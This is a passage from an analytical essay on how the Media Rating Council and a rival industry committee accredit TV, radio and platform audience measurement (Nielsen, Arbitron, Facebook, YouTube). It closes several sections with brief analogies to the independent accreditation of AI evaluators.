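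Crawford thought the bill would put too much power in the hands of broadcasters. A large media company could have four or five votes on the Council through its networks and stations, while an advertising agency had one. She said five or six companies could delay a system that hurt them, and that the bill would have kept people meters out of the largest cities. The dates in the table suggest a smaller effect. If conditional accreditation had been enough for a launch, waiting for it would have delayed Nielsen by between six weeks and a little over five months in the four cities that received it. But the bill would also have made a vote against accreditation more valuable, because a station that helped to block accreditation could have kept the old ratings instead of having to accept the new ones, as it did under the voluntary system.

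Whiting's best argument was that compulsory self-regulation would have many of the disadvantages of government oversight "without the protection of formal rulemaking processes or public accountability". A public agency normally has to give reasons that a court can review, whereas the Council kept its audits secret and its members had money at stake. Crawford concluded that if accreditation became compulsory, perhaps nobody with a stake in the result should vote.

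The bill never became law, and the hearing suggests why. Associations of advertisers and agencies opposed it, as did BET and TV One, two channels for Black viewers. Univision was neutral. The Council had not asked for the bill, and Ivie cared more about audits before launch than about compulsory accreditation. The Federal Trade Commission had already told Burns that self-regulation could work better than government regulation, and Burns himself would have preferred a voluntary solution. Nielsen further weakened the case for the bill by promising to complete an audit before any future launch.

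### The voluntary code

Ivie hoped the ratings services and the Council's members would agree on a voluntary code by October 2005, but the Council's board did not adopt it until December 2008. The code addressed the main grievance of 2004 with a rule that a service complete an audit and a committee review before it sells a replacement product. Under the code, the service should also give "strong consideration" to keeping the old product until the new one is accredited.

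Many of the code's other duties require only "best efforts", which the Council defines as commercially reasonable efforts. If a service repeatedly or willfully breaks the code, the Council can publicize the breach, suspend the service from the accreditation process or refer the matter to a federal agency, but it cannot stop a launch. These penalties may matter to a company that wants the Council's approval, but suspension from a voluntary process is a weak threat to a company that doesn't need that approval.

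### Arbitron's portable people meter

Arbitron's portable people meter requires less effort from its users than Nielsen's push-button meter did. Radio stations add an inaudible code to their broadcasts, and a small device that each volunteer carries detects the code and logs the station and the time. The device records stations that people hear in shops or other people's cars and would never have written in a diary. It also leaves out hours that loyal listeners only assumed they had spent with a favourite station. A station with a small, devoted audience could lose ratings because the new measurement was better.

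But it could also lose them because the sample was bad. Black and Hispanic broadcasters complained that Arbitron's panels were too small and contained too few young minority listeners, and that recruiting by telephone missed people who had only a mobile phone. Suppose 5% of a group listens to a station. The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points in a random sample of 600 people from that group, but about 2.8 points, more than half the rating itself, in a sample of 60. The ratings of a station that depends on one group can therefore swing widely by chance, while a station with a broad audience is measured on the whole panel. However, a small sample does not push ratings down unless the people missing from the panel listen differently from those in it.

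By December 2009, the Council had accredited two markets, Houston and Riverside. Ivie reported that it had denied accreditation in Philadelphia and New York and was still considering the rest. Arbitron had recruited its Houston panel by postal address and its Philadelphia and New York panels by telephone. That fits the broadcasters' complaint, but Arbitron also recruited its Riverside panel by telephone, and Riverside passed its first audit, so the recruitment method cannot be the whole explanation. The Council's committee was also watching how many panel members aged 18 to 34 supplied usable data each day, so its concerns overlapped with the broadcasters'.

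Arbitron began selling the Philadelphia ratings in March 2007, a month before the Council reviewed the first audit and denied accreditation. The Council denied accreditation in New York in November 2007 and upheld that decision after a second audit in July 2008. Arbitron began selling the New York ratings that September anyway, and its last diary report there covered spring 2008.

The attorneys general of New York and New Jersey then used a power that the Council did not have. In October 2008 they sued Arbitron, alleging that its ratings undercounted minority listeners and that it had misled customers about the ratings. Arbitron settled both cases in January 2009. It could keep selling the ratings but agreed to improve its recruitment of minority listeners and to continue working towards accreditation. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into the meter later that year.

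Arbitron entered eleven more markets in 2009, after the Council had adopted its code. The Council reviewed an audit for each market in the month sales began, but it had not granted accreditation in any of them by December. This improved on Nielsen's launches without an audit and roughly met the code's minimum.

Edolphus Towns, a New York congressman, chaired a House committee hearing on the meter that December. Ivie said it would be difficult, if not impossible, for another body to match the Council's expertise. He did not ask Congress for the power to make Arbitron wait, although he had been unable to persuade it to do so.

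### Sunbeam's lawsuit

Sunbeam Television, which owned the Fox affiliate WSVN in Miami, sued Nielsen. Nielsen had switched Miami to local people meters in 2008, and Sunbeam said that WSVN's ratings immediately fell by about half, costing it about $1 million a month in advertising. It accused Nielsen of using restrictive contracts and other means to keep out competitors, leaving customers with an inferior product.

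To sue under antitrust law, Sunbeam had to show that a competitor would have been willing and able to offer a better service if Nielsen had not excluded it. Sunbeam named three possible competitors, including Arbitron, which had left television ratings in 1993. The trial court found too little evidence that any of them met this test. In 2013 the appeals court agreed that Sunbeam had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether Nielsen had broken the law.

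The evidence in the case also gave little support to Sunbeam's claim about accuracy. Hill notes that none of Sunbeam's witnesses, expert or otherwise, could say categorically that people meters were worse than the system they replaced. Sunbeam also owned two stations in Boston, and there was no evidence that it was unhappy with its people-meter ratings there. Nielsen argued that Sunbeam simply wanted its old ratings back. That reading is reasonable, though a company might also have little reason to investigate a faulty meter where its ratings were good.

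### Telling a bad method from a bad result

Some objections clearly had merit, whoever made them. The Council had its own evidence of faults in New York, Nielsen acknowledged the problem, and there was a plausible reason why faults would remove heavy viewers and large families. The complaint about launching without an audit was also sound, because customers could not judge the new ratings before they had to trade on them. The claim that the old ratings were correct was much weaker. No one at the 2005 hearing produced good evidence for it, and Metzger, one of Nielsen's harshest critics, said no one knew which system was more accurate.

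News Corporation's motives are easier to judge. The dispute began after its stations did badly in preliminary data, and the coalition it funded fell silent no later than about a year after its first anniversary campaign. The coalition resurfaced to applaud an eight-year ratings deal between News Corporation and Nielsen, according to MediaPost's *Don't Count Us Out Counts Nielsen Back In*. But a self-interested complaint can still be correct. Stations that lost viewers had much more reason to look for faults in the meters than cable channels that gained them. An overseer who dismissed every complaint from those stations would have missed the problem with large households.

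AI developers will have similar incentives. If an evaluator improves its elicitation and a model then appears more dangerous, the developer has a reason to attack the new test, and may also know better than anyone where the test is wrong.

To settle such a dispute, someone has to measure the same thing independently. From the 1960s, the television networks paid for research on the quality of Nielsen's ratings, including telephone surveys that asked people what they were watching at that moment. When a new method in Chicago caused an earlier dispute, the industry commissioned an independent study, and Nielsen sometimes paid half the cost of such work. By Metzger's account, this research effectively ended in 1999, when the networks stopped funding his laboratory. Five years later, broadcasters and Nielsen were arguing about whether Black viewers had left Fox for cable, and nobody had a recent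 independent survey to check.

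## Nielsen's suspension in 2021 and its return

In 2021 Nielsen again faced complaints that it was missing viewers. This time the Council (the MRC in the trade press) suspended the accreditation of Nielsen's national television ratings. Most advertisers and networks kept using the ratings.

### From a panel of homes to a national rating

A rating is the percentage of a population that watched a show. Nielsen estimates it from meters in a panel of roughly 40,000 homes. Nielsen's slides *Testing Remote Recruitment in a TV Measurement Panel* (2021) describe choosing homes by area probability sampling (picking areas at random, then homes within them), recruiting partly in person, and giving households continuing incentives. Nielsen then weights the results so that people from groups with too few panel members count for more. If the panel members aged 18 to 49 who watched a show represent 1.3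 million people after weighting, and Nielsen puts the whole age group at 130 million, the show's rating among people that age is 1.0.

Field staff also visited the homes to keep the measurements accurate, but they stopped going inside during the pandemic. The Video Advertising Bureau, a trade body of television sellers, counted an average of 36,957 panel respondents a day with usable data in February 2020 and 29,456 a year later. VAB (2021) does not make clear whether these were households or people. Losing a fifth of a random sample raises the standard error by about 12%, but it makes ratings too high as often as too low.

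An undercount must have another cause. Imagine 100 panel homes, 60 of them watching television. The meters have failed in five homes, three of which are watching. If Nielsen notices the failures and drops the five homes, it finds 57 of 95 watching, which is still 60%. If it treats the five as switched off, it finds 57 of 100 watching instead of 60, an undercount of 5%. The networks suspected errors of this sort. According to TheWrap's *Nielsen Undercounted Viewers During Pandemic, Audit Finds*, they argued that Nielsen was still counting homes whose residents might have left.

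### The complaint and the money behind it

The VAB presented its figures to the press in April 2021. Its members sell advertising, so they had a financial stake in the figures and little reason to look for overcounts. Fortune (2022) reported that David Zaslav, then chief executive of Discovery, told investors on an August earnings call that "we've lost money".

On 10 May the Council announced that Nielsen had understated total television use by people aged 18 to 49 by about 2–6% in February 2021. A related measure, persons using television, was 1–5% too low in the same age group. Neither range covers children or older viewers. Radio & Television Business Report's *Nielsen Shares With MRC Confirmed Audience Estimate 'Understatement'* shows that the finding rested on Nielsen's own analyses, although TheWrap called it an audit. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own errors, so Nielsen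 almost certainly did undercount viewing, but nobody had independently measured by how much.

According to VideoNuze, Nielsen replied that 93% of the changes in major networks' ratings for this age group were no more than 0.02 rating points. But many shows have small ratings. For a show with a rating of 0.5, a change of 0.02 is 4% of the audience.

A 4% undercount can force a network to give away airtime. For example, a network might promise an advertiser that people aged 18 to 49 will see its ads 100 million times, at $40 per thousand viewings, for a total of $4 million. The real audience is as large as promised, but Nielsen reports only 96 million viewings. The network has to make up the shortfall, usually by running extra ads free. Because Nielsen undercounts viewings of the extra ads too, the network must deliver about 4.2 million more real viewings, worth about $167,000 at the agreed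 price. On $1 billion of such deals, it would give away about $42 million of airtime.

The VAB used a simpler calculation. Next TV's *How Nielsen Undercount Revelations Will Affect The Upfront* reports that the VAB started with February's advertising sales of $3.9 billion and concluded that each 1% of undercounting would cost the industry $468 million, which is 1% of a year's sales at that rate. This assumes that prices never adjust. If buyers and sellers both expect Nielsen to miss 4% of viewers, a network can ask for $41.67 per thousand counted viewers instead of $40 and lose nothing. An undercount hurts sellers most when it is unexpected or when it affects one network more than its rivals.

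### The pause Nielsen wanted and the suspension it got

Nielsen's local ratings had been on "hiatus", a pause in accreditation, since January 2021. In June the Council reported an undercount in local viewing as well. In July the VAB asked the Council to suspend the national service's accreditation, alleging that Nielsen had broken at least five of the Minimum Standards.

On 11 August Nielsen asked for an accreditation hiatus of up to six months for its national ratings too. Nielsen (2021) said it remained confident in its data and wanted to focus on fixing the panel and developing Nielsen One, a product for measuring television and digital viewing together. The VAB's president, Sean Cunningham, compared the request to an employee saying "you can't fire me, I quit", according to MediaPost's *Nielsen Puts National Ratings Accreditation On 'Hiatus'* (2021).

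The Council's television committee discussed the request on 12 August and referred it to the board. Daily Research News' *Nielsen Requests MRC Accreditation Pause* (2021) reports that Ivie publicly said the national service also had "deep-rooted" problems, many of them older than the pandemic. The Council therefore seems to have had its own reasons, beyond the VAB's complaint. On 1 September it announced that the board had voted to suspend accreditation of both the national and the local services, effective mid-September (Digital TV News, *MRC suspends accreditation of Nielsen local TV services*, 2021).

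Nielsen would have lost its accreditation for a time under either a hiatus or a suspension. A hiatus also stops the audits, and it would have let Nielsen present the loss as its own choice. The Council suspends a service for documented breaches of its standards or operational failures, and Nielsen's audits continued during the suspension.

### What Nielsen repaired

By late October 2021 the panel was back above 40,000 homes, and Nielsen planned to reach 41,600 early in 2022, according to AdExchanger's *An Update On Nielsen's Reaccreditation Journey And What's Next For The MRC*. It is unclear how much this cost. Since the panel had largely regained its size within two months of the vote, Nielsen must have begun the work before the vote. It would presumably have sent its staff back into homes as the pandemic eased, regardless of what the Council did.

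The Council restored accreditation to the national service on 17 April 2023, 19 months after the suspension. In the Council's *MRC Reinstates Accreditation of Nielsen National Television Service* (2023), Ivie said that its audit had shown the repairs worked and that two commitments had been "especially critical" to the decision. Nielsen had promised to improve its estimates of how many homes get television only over the internet, and to tell customers more about the uncertainty in its ratings. The suspension probably contributed more to these promises than to the larger panel. Nielsen had already acknowledged that leaving out broadband-only homes biased its figures, according to S&P Global (2021).

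The restoration covered only the traditional national ratings. It excluded Nielsen One, several digital products and the local service, which was still unaccredited in spring 2024, according to Digiday.

### Why advertisers kept trading on Nielsen

Television networks sell much of the coming season's advertising in annual negotiations called the upfront. The 2022 upfront was the obvious time for customers to leave Nielsen over the suspension, because Nielsen had no accreditation and NBCUniversal, for one, had turned to a rival measurement company, iSpot. But S&P Global later reported that networks and advertisers still based most of that year's deals on Nielsen's data.

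Ad buyers and sellers continued to rely on Nielsen after the suspension ended. TVB's *Nielsen Remains Currency of the TV Realm in 2023-24 Upfront* reports that a majority of sales in 2023 were based on Nielsen, and MediaPost's *Nielsen Dominating Upfront Currency, Once Again* says the vast majority of 2025 upfront deals would base their guarantees on Nielsen.

Rivals did win some business. One agency, Horizon, negotiated more than $100 million in guarantees at a single upfront using VideoAmp, another competitor. AdExchanger's *The Conversation About Alt TV Currencies Is Getting Real* called this "a drop in the bucket" in a market worth billions. When Nielsen decided to stop selling its panel ratings on their own, AdExchanger's *Nielsen's Long-Awaited Measurement Offering Is Ready For The Upfronts* reported that roughly 60% of marketers had used an alternative in the previous year, many of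 them alongside Nielsen, for testing. That figure measures how many marketers tried a rival, not the rivals' share of spending, which was evidently much smaller.

This was partly because customers had no accredited national ratings to switch to. Nielsen's had been the only accredited national television ratings, according to Weissbrot in Campaign Asia. Comscore became the first alternative to win accreditation for national and local television in March 2024, eleven months after Nielsen's return.

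Switching is also slow and expensive. AdExchanger's *The 2024 Marketer's Guide To Alternative TV Currencies* explains that agencies have built their buying systems around Nielsen's data, and EMARKETER's *Despite interest in non-legacy currencies, Nielsen remains the top choice for upfronts* found that many advertisers could not afford two services. An advertiser that prefers VideoAmp's figures also has to find networks willing to sell on them.

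### Big Data + Panel

In January 2025 the Council accredited Nielsen's new national service, Big Data + Panel. The service combines Nielsen's panel with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions in 45 million households, according to TV Technology's *MRC Accredits Nielsen's Big Data + Panel National TV Measurement*. It was the first product the Council had accredited that combined a panel with such data and estimated individual people's viewing.

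The extra data greatly reduce random swings in a small channel's ratings. But a set-top box records the channel, not who is watching, so Nielsen uses a statistical model based on the panel to guess the ages and sexes of the people in each home. If the model makes the same mistake everywhere, adding more homes does not correct it. *Using Designed Data to Correct for Errors in Big Data* (AAPOR, 2023), a Nielsen presentation, lists such modelling errors among the weaknesses of big data.

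Trouble appeared within months. In the first half of 2025, the measured audience aged 25 to 54 was on average more than 10% smaller than a year earlier. The Council also noticed that some groups, including Spanish-speaking Hispanic viewers, were underrepresented in the panel, and that the panel alone gave different results from the combined service. In September 2025 it told Nielsen that it would have to do four things to keep its accreditation:

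- use an independent source for media-related universe estimates, such as how many homes have each kind of viewing technology
- make its model assign ages and other characteristics more accurately
- simplify its weighting and reduce its standard errors
- recruit more people from underrepresented groups.

The public learned of this only on 3 March 2026, from the Media Rating Council's *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026). By then Nielsen had adopted an independent survey for the first item and made progress on the last. It planned to change the model and the weighting in April, but postponed the changes to 31 August because customers asked for more time to study the effects. The Council called the delay reasonable in *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update* (2026) and left the accreditation in place.

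The planned correction to the model gives some idea of what had gone wrong. *Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the correction was meant to prevent a skew towards older residents that would make audiences under 55 look too small. Nielsen did not promise that anyone's ratings would rise.

The 2–6% figure from 2021, when the Council suspended Nielsen, and the 10% figure from four years later, when it did not, measure different things. The first is an estimate of the error itself, while the second is a fall in measured viewing, some of which may have been real. The VAB's complaint about timing is a stronger criticism of the Council than a comparison of these figures. Cunningham told The Current that the Council's statement came "about 10 months too late" and that the drawn-out process benefited only Nielsen. Advertisers and networks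 that were not following the Council's audits had spent those months trading on ratings without knowing that the Council doubted them.

The Council was less patient with Nielsen's radio ratings, which use the portable people meters that Nielsen acquired with Arbitron. *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Council disclosed it had revoked accreditation in Baltimore, Jacksonville, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh and denied it in 18 other markets. This could matter for television too. MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026) notes that Nielsen now uses the same kind of meter to estimate nationally how many people watch a set together.

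### Sanctioning a measurer that nobody can replace

People who think the process worked can make a good case. The Council acted against the largest company it oversees, refused the softer option Nielsen asked for, and waited for an audit before it restored accreditation. Nielsen's chief executive at the time, David Kenny, said the dispute had forced both sides to be more open. Advertising agencies, which had no interest in raising the networks' ratings, also backed the Council. Their trade association, the 4As, urged the industry to keep supporting it after critics questioned its value.

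The sceptical case is that customers complained and tested alternatives but kept trading on Nielsen. A penalty that drives away few customers has to work mainly through embarrassment, or through the fear that customers will eventually leave. That fear had some basis, since Digiday described the suspension as the "starting gun" for competition among currencies. But in March 2026 Nielsen was still the dominant currency, according to The Desk's *Media Ratings Council questions Nielsen's revised audience estimates* (2026).

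Both accounts are partly right. The Council found faults and got Nielsen to fix them, but it could not stop the market from using faulty ratings in the meantime. The 2025–2026 episode suggests that a threat can achieve about as much as a suspension, since Nielsen agreed to all four changes while it was still accredited. But the last of them were not due to take effect until 31 August 2026, almost a year after the Council's warning.

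Ivie said in 2021 that the Council hesitates to remove accreditation because doing so "devalues currency" and could destabilize trading. The Council's own members do that trading, so punishing Nielsen hurts them too. They may be growing more dependent on Nielsen. In June 2026 VideoAmp left the accreditation process, although it plans to reconsider in 2027, according to Daily Research News' *VideoAmp Withdrawn from Accreditation, MRC Confirms* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nielsen completed its purchase of DoubleVerify, which checks online advertising and holds Council accreditations of its own (Nielsen, 2026).

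An accreditor of AI evaluators could face this problem from the start, because so few organizations do the work. Suppose it found serious faults in the only evaluator able to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under a voluntary scheme, developers could keep using that evaluator, much as networks kept using Nielsen. If the law required an accredited evaluator, a suspension could delay every new model, and the accreditor would come under heavy pressure to ignore the faults. It could suspend the evaluator for one kind of test at a time, as the Council does with separate products and markets, but another evaluator would still have to be able to run that test.

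## Platforms that count their own audiences, and a rival certifier set up by television sellers

Nielsen estimates audiences for shows in which other companies sell advertising. Facebook and YouTube sell their own advertising and also count how many people see it, using records that only they hold. Both have submitted some of these counts to the Council for audit. In 2023, television sellers set up a second certifying body, the US Joint Industry Committee, which has certified three of Nielsen's competitors.

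### Facebook's average viewing time

In September 2016 Facebook admitted that for two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. Its published definition of this average, reproduced in ITPro's *Facebook overestimates time people spend watching videos*, was total viewing time divided by the number of people who had played the video. According to Finn's *Facebook acknowledges discrepancy that had overstated a video view metric*, Facebook had instead divided by the number of views that lasted at least three seconds.

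Suppose 100 people start a video. Forty leave after one second and sixty watch for ten seconds, for a total of 640 seconds. The true average is 6.4 seconds, but Facebook's formula divides the total by only the 60 people who stayed and gives 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high.

If each person plays the video once, the size of the error depends only on the share of plays that end within three seconds. Facebook told an ad-buying agency that the averages were 60–80% too high, according to Fortune (2018), which implies that about 38–44% of plays ended that quickly. Advertisers who sued Facebook put the error at 150–900%, which would mean that 60–90% of plays did.

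Facebook held the records that could have shown whose percentages were right, and the advertisers saw about 80,000 pages of them only because they had sued. They said the pages showed that Facebook had known of the error since January 2015, about twenty months before it told its customers. In October 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $40 million to settle the case but maintained that the suit was without merit, according to *Facebook Will Pay $40 Million to Settle Advertiser Lawsuits* (Morris, 2019). The settlement did not resolve the dispute over the percentages.

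It is also unclear how much the error cost anyone. Fortune noted that the averages did not relate to paid advertisements, though they could have made Facebook look like a more active place for video than it was. But Streaming Media's *Facebook Will Pay $40M Fine for Overstating Video Ad Metrics* says advertisers relied on the averages to judge their ads.

Advertisers could not have caught this mistake because they saw only the resulting average, but an auditor who compared Facebook's definition with its calculations probably would have.

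### Eight years of audits

In February 2017 Facebook promised to let the Council audit its figures. It would not say when the audit would start, and it was unclear whether accreditation would follow, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Slowly Embraces MRC, Agrees To Independent Audit*. Facebook later gave itself 18 months to win accreditation for counting impressions (each showing of an ad), measuring viewability (whether enough of the ad was on screen for long enough to be seen), and selling video ads based on two-second views, according to Research Live's *Facebook seeks accreditation for ad metrics*. The plan covered Facebook, Instagram and Audience Network, through which Facebook places ads in other companies' apps.

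Facebook received its first accreditation in April 2018, fourteen months after the promise. It covered only the number of ads served in the news feeds. Axios' *Facebook receives accreditation in long-awaited metrics audit* (2018) reported that the viewability audit was under way and that the two-second video audit had not begun.

The next audit went badly. *Facebook May Lose Accreditation Over Falsified Ad Measurements* (Low, 2020) relays a Wall Street Journal report on a warning letter from the Council, which the newspaper obtained in 2020. Facebook had not properly separated its video figures from those for static ads, so advertisers could not make meaningful comparisons. The Council also wanted to know more about fake accounts and the ads shown to them. Citing the pandemic, Facebook had asked the auditors at Ernst & Young to indefinitely delay a separate effort to reconcile its figures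 with those of outside measurement firms.

The Council gave Facebook 60 days to respond with detailed plans or risk being denied accreditation for video and losing the accreditation it already had. One advertising executive complained that platforms were "grading their own homework". But losing accreditation would have had no formal consequence, and Facebook had just reported quarterly advertising revenue of more than $17 billion.

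Facebook stayed in the process and eventually won more accreditations. In a February 2025 letter to Meta, Facebook's parent company, the Media Rating Council (2025) renewed accreditation for Meta's count of two-second video plays in the Facebook and Instagram apps, which excludes bots and other invalid traffic. It also accredited several of Meta's video viewability figures for the first time, eight years after Facebook had promised an audit. The letter's list of accredited metrics does not include average viewing time, which had started the trouble, or anything measured on Audience Network.

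### Who decides what the auditors see

Meta's brand safety audits show how much control a platform keeps. Brand safety means keeping ads away from content that could embarrass the advertiser, such as violence or hate speech. In October 2022 the Council accredited Meta's controls for ads inside Facebook videos and in Instant Articles, a format for news stories. The accreditation did not cover the Facebook feed or any of Instagram, where many people spend their time (Ivie, 2022).

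The Council added both feeds in June 2025, but only for content in English and Spanish. The Media Rating Council (2025) still excluded Reels, Stories, Marketplace, Messenger, Threads and several other places where Meta shows ads. It also excluded misinformation, because it was still assessing Community Notes, the user-written corrections that had replaced Meta's fact-checking program.

Three months later Meta told the Council that it would stop taking part in the annual brand-safety audits, and the Council revoked the accreditation. MediaPost's *Meta Loses MRC Accreditation For Instagram, Facebook Feeds* reports that Meta kept its accreditations for counting ads and said it was more focused on measurements by outside firms. Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, a watchdog group, thought Meta probably saw the audits as an unnecessary expense and perhaps as a liability, given its changing content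 policies. Either motive would have been enough, since Meta lost little by leaving except the accreditation.

Other platforms have limited their audits in similar ways. In the third quarter of 2025 Snap withdrew its desktop figures from the audit process and kept its accreditation for the mobile app, according to the Media Rating Council (2025). TikTok left the process altogether that December, which the Media Rating Council (2026) attributed to TikTok's "lack of intent to engage in third-party audit".

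Auditing a platform piece by piece makes sense because auditors have to test each placement separately, and controls that work on English text may fail on Tamil video. An audit that waited until everything was ready might never finish. But a platform can also submit only the parts most likely to pass, and the Council has no way to inspect figures the platform withholds.

Advertisers can allow for the gaps only if they know about them. YouTube was the first platform to win accreditation for content-level brand safety, and in 2026 the Council extended it to Shorts, YouTube's short videos. Ron Pinelli, a senior Council official, told Adalytics, a firm that investigates online advertising, that the brand-safety audit did not cover live streams, children's videos, or the ad at the top of YouTube's home page (*Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*). It also left out Google Video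 Partners, the outside sites and apps where Google places video ads. The Council had not stated this exclusion because it thought the word "YouTube" implied it. Pinelli conceded that the Council needed to be more explicit, and the Council now publishes the accreditation letters of all accredited services.

### Verification firms and borrowed data

Advertisers also hire verification firms, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, to check whether an ad was on screen, reached a real person, and appeared beside suitable content. These firms can measure many ads with their own software, but for ads on YouTube and Facebook they process data that the platform supplies. Pinelli said the Council does not consider such work on Google's data "direct independent measurement" and labels it third-party reporting.

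When the Council accredited DoubleVerify's figures for Facebook and Instagram, the audit included parts of Facebook's data collection as well as DoubleVerify's processing, according to MediaPost's *MRC Accredits DoubleVerify To Measure Facebook, Instagram Impressions*. This makes errors less likely where data passes between the two companies. However, an advertiser who gets the same total from Facebook and DoubleVerify has still seen only one measurement, because both totals start from Facebook's records.

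Accredited verifiers can sometimes provide figures for a platform that avoids audits. In April 2026, four months after TikTok left the process, the Council accredited DoubleVerify's measurement of video ads in TikTok's app (Media Rating Council, 2026). In August, Nielsen agreed to buy DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion. According to TheWrap's *Nielsen to Acquire DoubleVerify for Over $2 Billion*, the purchase would give Nielsen a "layer of independent verification". DoubleVerify could not independently check Nielsen once Nielsen owned it, though it may well be independent of TikTok.

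The verifiers' own claims led to a dispute over labels. PPC Land reports that for about seven years firms marketed tools as "brand safety" that checked only keywords or web addresses. Such a tool might approve a video because its title was harmless. A 2018 industry standard had already defined brand safety as requiring analysis of the content itself. In October 2025 the Council restricted the term to firms that can analyse images, video and audio, and gave the others until April 2026 to comply. DoubleVerify states in a summary of its accreditations that "property-level brand suitability", its term for judging a whole site or app, is not content-level brand safety. The distinction is correct, but a busy media buyer could easily miss the note it appears in.

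### An accredited process and a correct result

In its letters to Meta, the Council explains that accreditation means Meta's figures comply with the relevant standards and with the procedures Meta described in its manuals and its answers to the Council's questionnaire. The Council is therefore vouching for how Meta produces the figures, without promising that any particular figure is right.

Platforms and journalists often take accreditation to mean more than it does. Google announced in *YouTube achieves MRC brand safety milestone* that accreditation "confirms the effectiveness" of its brand-safety systems. On its help pages, Google makes the more modest claim that the same accreditation shows YouTube's ads and error rate adhere to industry standards for processes and controls. MediaPost wrote that the Council had decided Meta's feeds were "safe for brands".

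Suppose a platform shows ten billion ads and correctly reports that 1% of them appeared beside unsuitable content. Its process could deserve accreditation, even though 100 million ads appeared in the wrong place. A sound process can also produce a misleading number. An audit would have exposed Facebook's viewing-time error, because the formula Facebook stated differed from the one it used. But if Facebook had openly defined the average the way it calculated it, auditors could have confirmed that it followed its definition, and many advertisers would still have assumed that the average included people who left after a second.

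AI developers have much the same control over evidence as platforms do. An accreditor could have judged METR's procedures for assessing Anthropic to be excellent without learning whether the scores Anthropic supplied were correct.

### The Joint Industry Committee

Television sellers founded the US Joint Industry Committee (JIC) in January 2023, when Nielsen's national ratings had no accreditation. Advertising agencies joined later. One of the JIC's main aims was to increase competition in audience measurement, according to Kidscreen's *Three potential Nielsen rivals get a big go-ahead* (2025). The JIC certifies several competing companies, whereas joint industry committees in many other countries commission a single set of ratings for the whole market.

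By spring 2024 the committee's members included nine media companies, such as Fox, NBCUniversal, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, and eight agency groups, such as GroupM, Omnicom and Publicis. The VAB, which had led the complaints against Nielsen, and OpenAP, which ran the committee, were also members. OpenAP is a for-profit company that sells ad targeting and measurement, and television networks own it. MediaPost's *The MRC Vs. The JIC*, a commentary from October 2023, called this an obvious conflict of interest and pointed out that no advertisers belonged to the committee.

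Certification had two stages. Companies first answered a detailed request for information, which the committee scored with a published rubric, according to the U.S. Joint Industry Committee. In September 2023 the committee conditionally certified Comscore, iSpot and VideoAmp, and it then evaluated their data. In April 2024 a majority of the full committee voted to certify Comscore and VideoAmp, as its measurement subcommittee had proposed, according to TV Technology's *JIC Certifies Comscore and VideoAmp Ahead of 2025 Upfronts*. iSpot received full certification later. The committee has not certified Nielsen.

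Comscore was first certified without meeting the committee's benchmark for specific age groups, although television deals commonly guarantee an audience in a particular age group. It met the benchmark only in 2025, according to VideoAmp's *U.S. Joint Industry Committee Completes Audit of Certified Currencies* (2025). Next TV's *iSpot Gets Joint Industry Council's Certification for New Cross-Media Methodology* reports that iSpot had already met the benchmark when it was certified.

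### What the two bodies test

Many people in the industry wondered how JIC certification differed from Council accreditation. In spring 2024 the two bodies agreed on an explanation, described in Next TV's *JIC, MRC Announce Accord On Roles In Judging Measurement Companies*. The JIC judged whether a company's data were ready for use in advertising deals, and acknowledged that the Council "goes much further" in auditing methods. The JIC wanted companies to hold both approvals, and would certify a company that offered national ratings only if it was in "active audit" with the Council. Ivie called the JIC's work valuable and said buyers and sellers should decide which currencies to use.

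| | Media Rating Council | Joint Industry Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the service have an acceptable method, describe it honestly and follow it? | Can buyers and sellers use the data to plan, price and settle deals? |
| Evidence | An accounting firm inspects the service's records, samples and calculations | The company answers questions and supplies data for testing |
| Decision | Board vote after committee review | Majority vote of the full committee |
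| Renewal | Audit at least once a year | Recertification every two years |
| VideoAmp in late 2026 | Left the process in June without accreditation | Certified for 2026–28 |

In the JIC's 2025 review, held between certifications, Comscore, iSpot and VideoAmp each answered more than 100 questions and supplied two years of data on individual ads and broadcasts, according to Marketing Dive. The committee ran at least 699 tests, including some on sports, to check that the data were complete enough for planning, pricing and settling deals. This work is useful because a ratings service with an excellent method might still deliver its files too late, or in a form that an agency's software can't read.

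But the JIC also passed VideoAmp, whose method it could not fully assess. Its reviewers reported that VideoAmp had given limited detail in some answers, which made parts of its methodology harder to evaluate, according to MediaPost's *JIC Issues Updated Measurement Provider Analysis*. VideoAmp had also supplied no data on African American or Hispanic audiences, the groups at the centre of the disputes over people meters. The JIC still concluded that all three companies had met or exceeded its benchmarks.

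VideoAmp's executive chairman, Peter Liguori, welcomed the result as a "JIC accreditation" that showed the need for higher standards. If the head of a certified company uses the Council's term for the JIC's decision, customers can hardly be expected to distinguish accreditation from certification.

### More competition or an easier judge

Supporters of a second certifier can point to the Council's slowness. A new ratings service needs customers to pay for its development, but many customers hesitate to trade on ratings that nobody has approved. A quicker test of basic readiness could help the service get started. The Council lacked the money to move quickly on new companies, even according to the MediaPost commentary, which was hostile to the JIC. The JIC was also more open than the Council in one respect. It told the public what was missing from VideoAmp's answers, whereas the Council had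 kept its 2025 concerns about Nielsen confidential for months.

The first argument against the JIC is that television sellers set it up. The commentary imagined a new company that adjusts its data to make audiences look slightly larger than Nielsen's. Networks pay most of the cost of ratings and would welcome the higher numbers. Checks on whether data are complete and usable might not reveal a small, uniform increase. Agencies on the committee have a reason to object, since their clients would pay for viewers who don't exist, but they would have to notice the increase first. There is no evidence that Comscore, iSpot or VideoAmp has done this.

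The requirement for an active Council audit was meant to stop companies from using certification to avoid accreditation, but VideoAmp's history suggests that it was a weak safeguard. The JIC fully certified VideoAmp in April 2024, three months before the company completed a preliminary assessment with the Council. VideoAmp announced its entry into the audit itself in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *VideoAmp initiates MRC audit process* (2025), and left the process in June 2026. The JIC recertified it that September, along with Comscore and iSpot, according to MediaPost's *U.S. JIC Recertifies Comscore, iSpot, VideoAmp For 'Transactability'* (2026). By then, VideoAmp apparently no longer met the 2024 accord's audit requirement.

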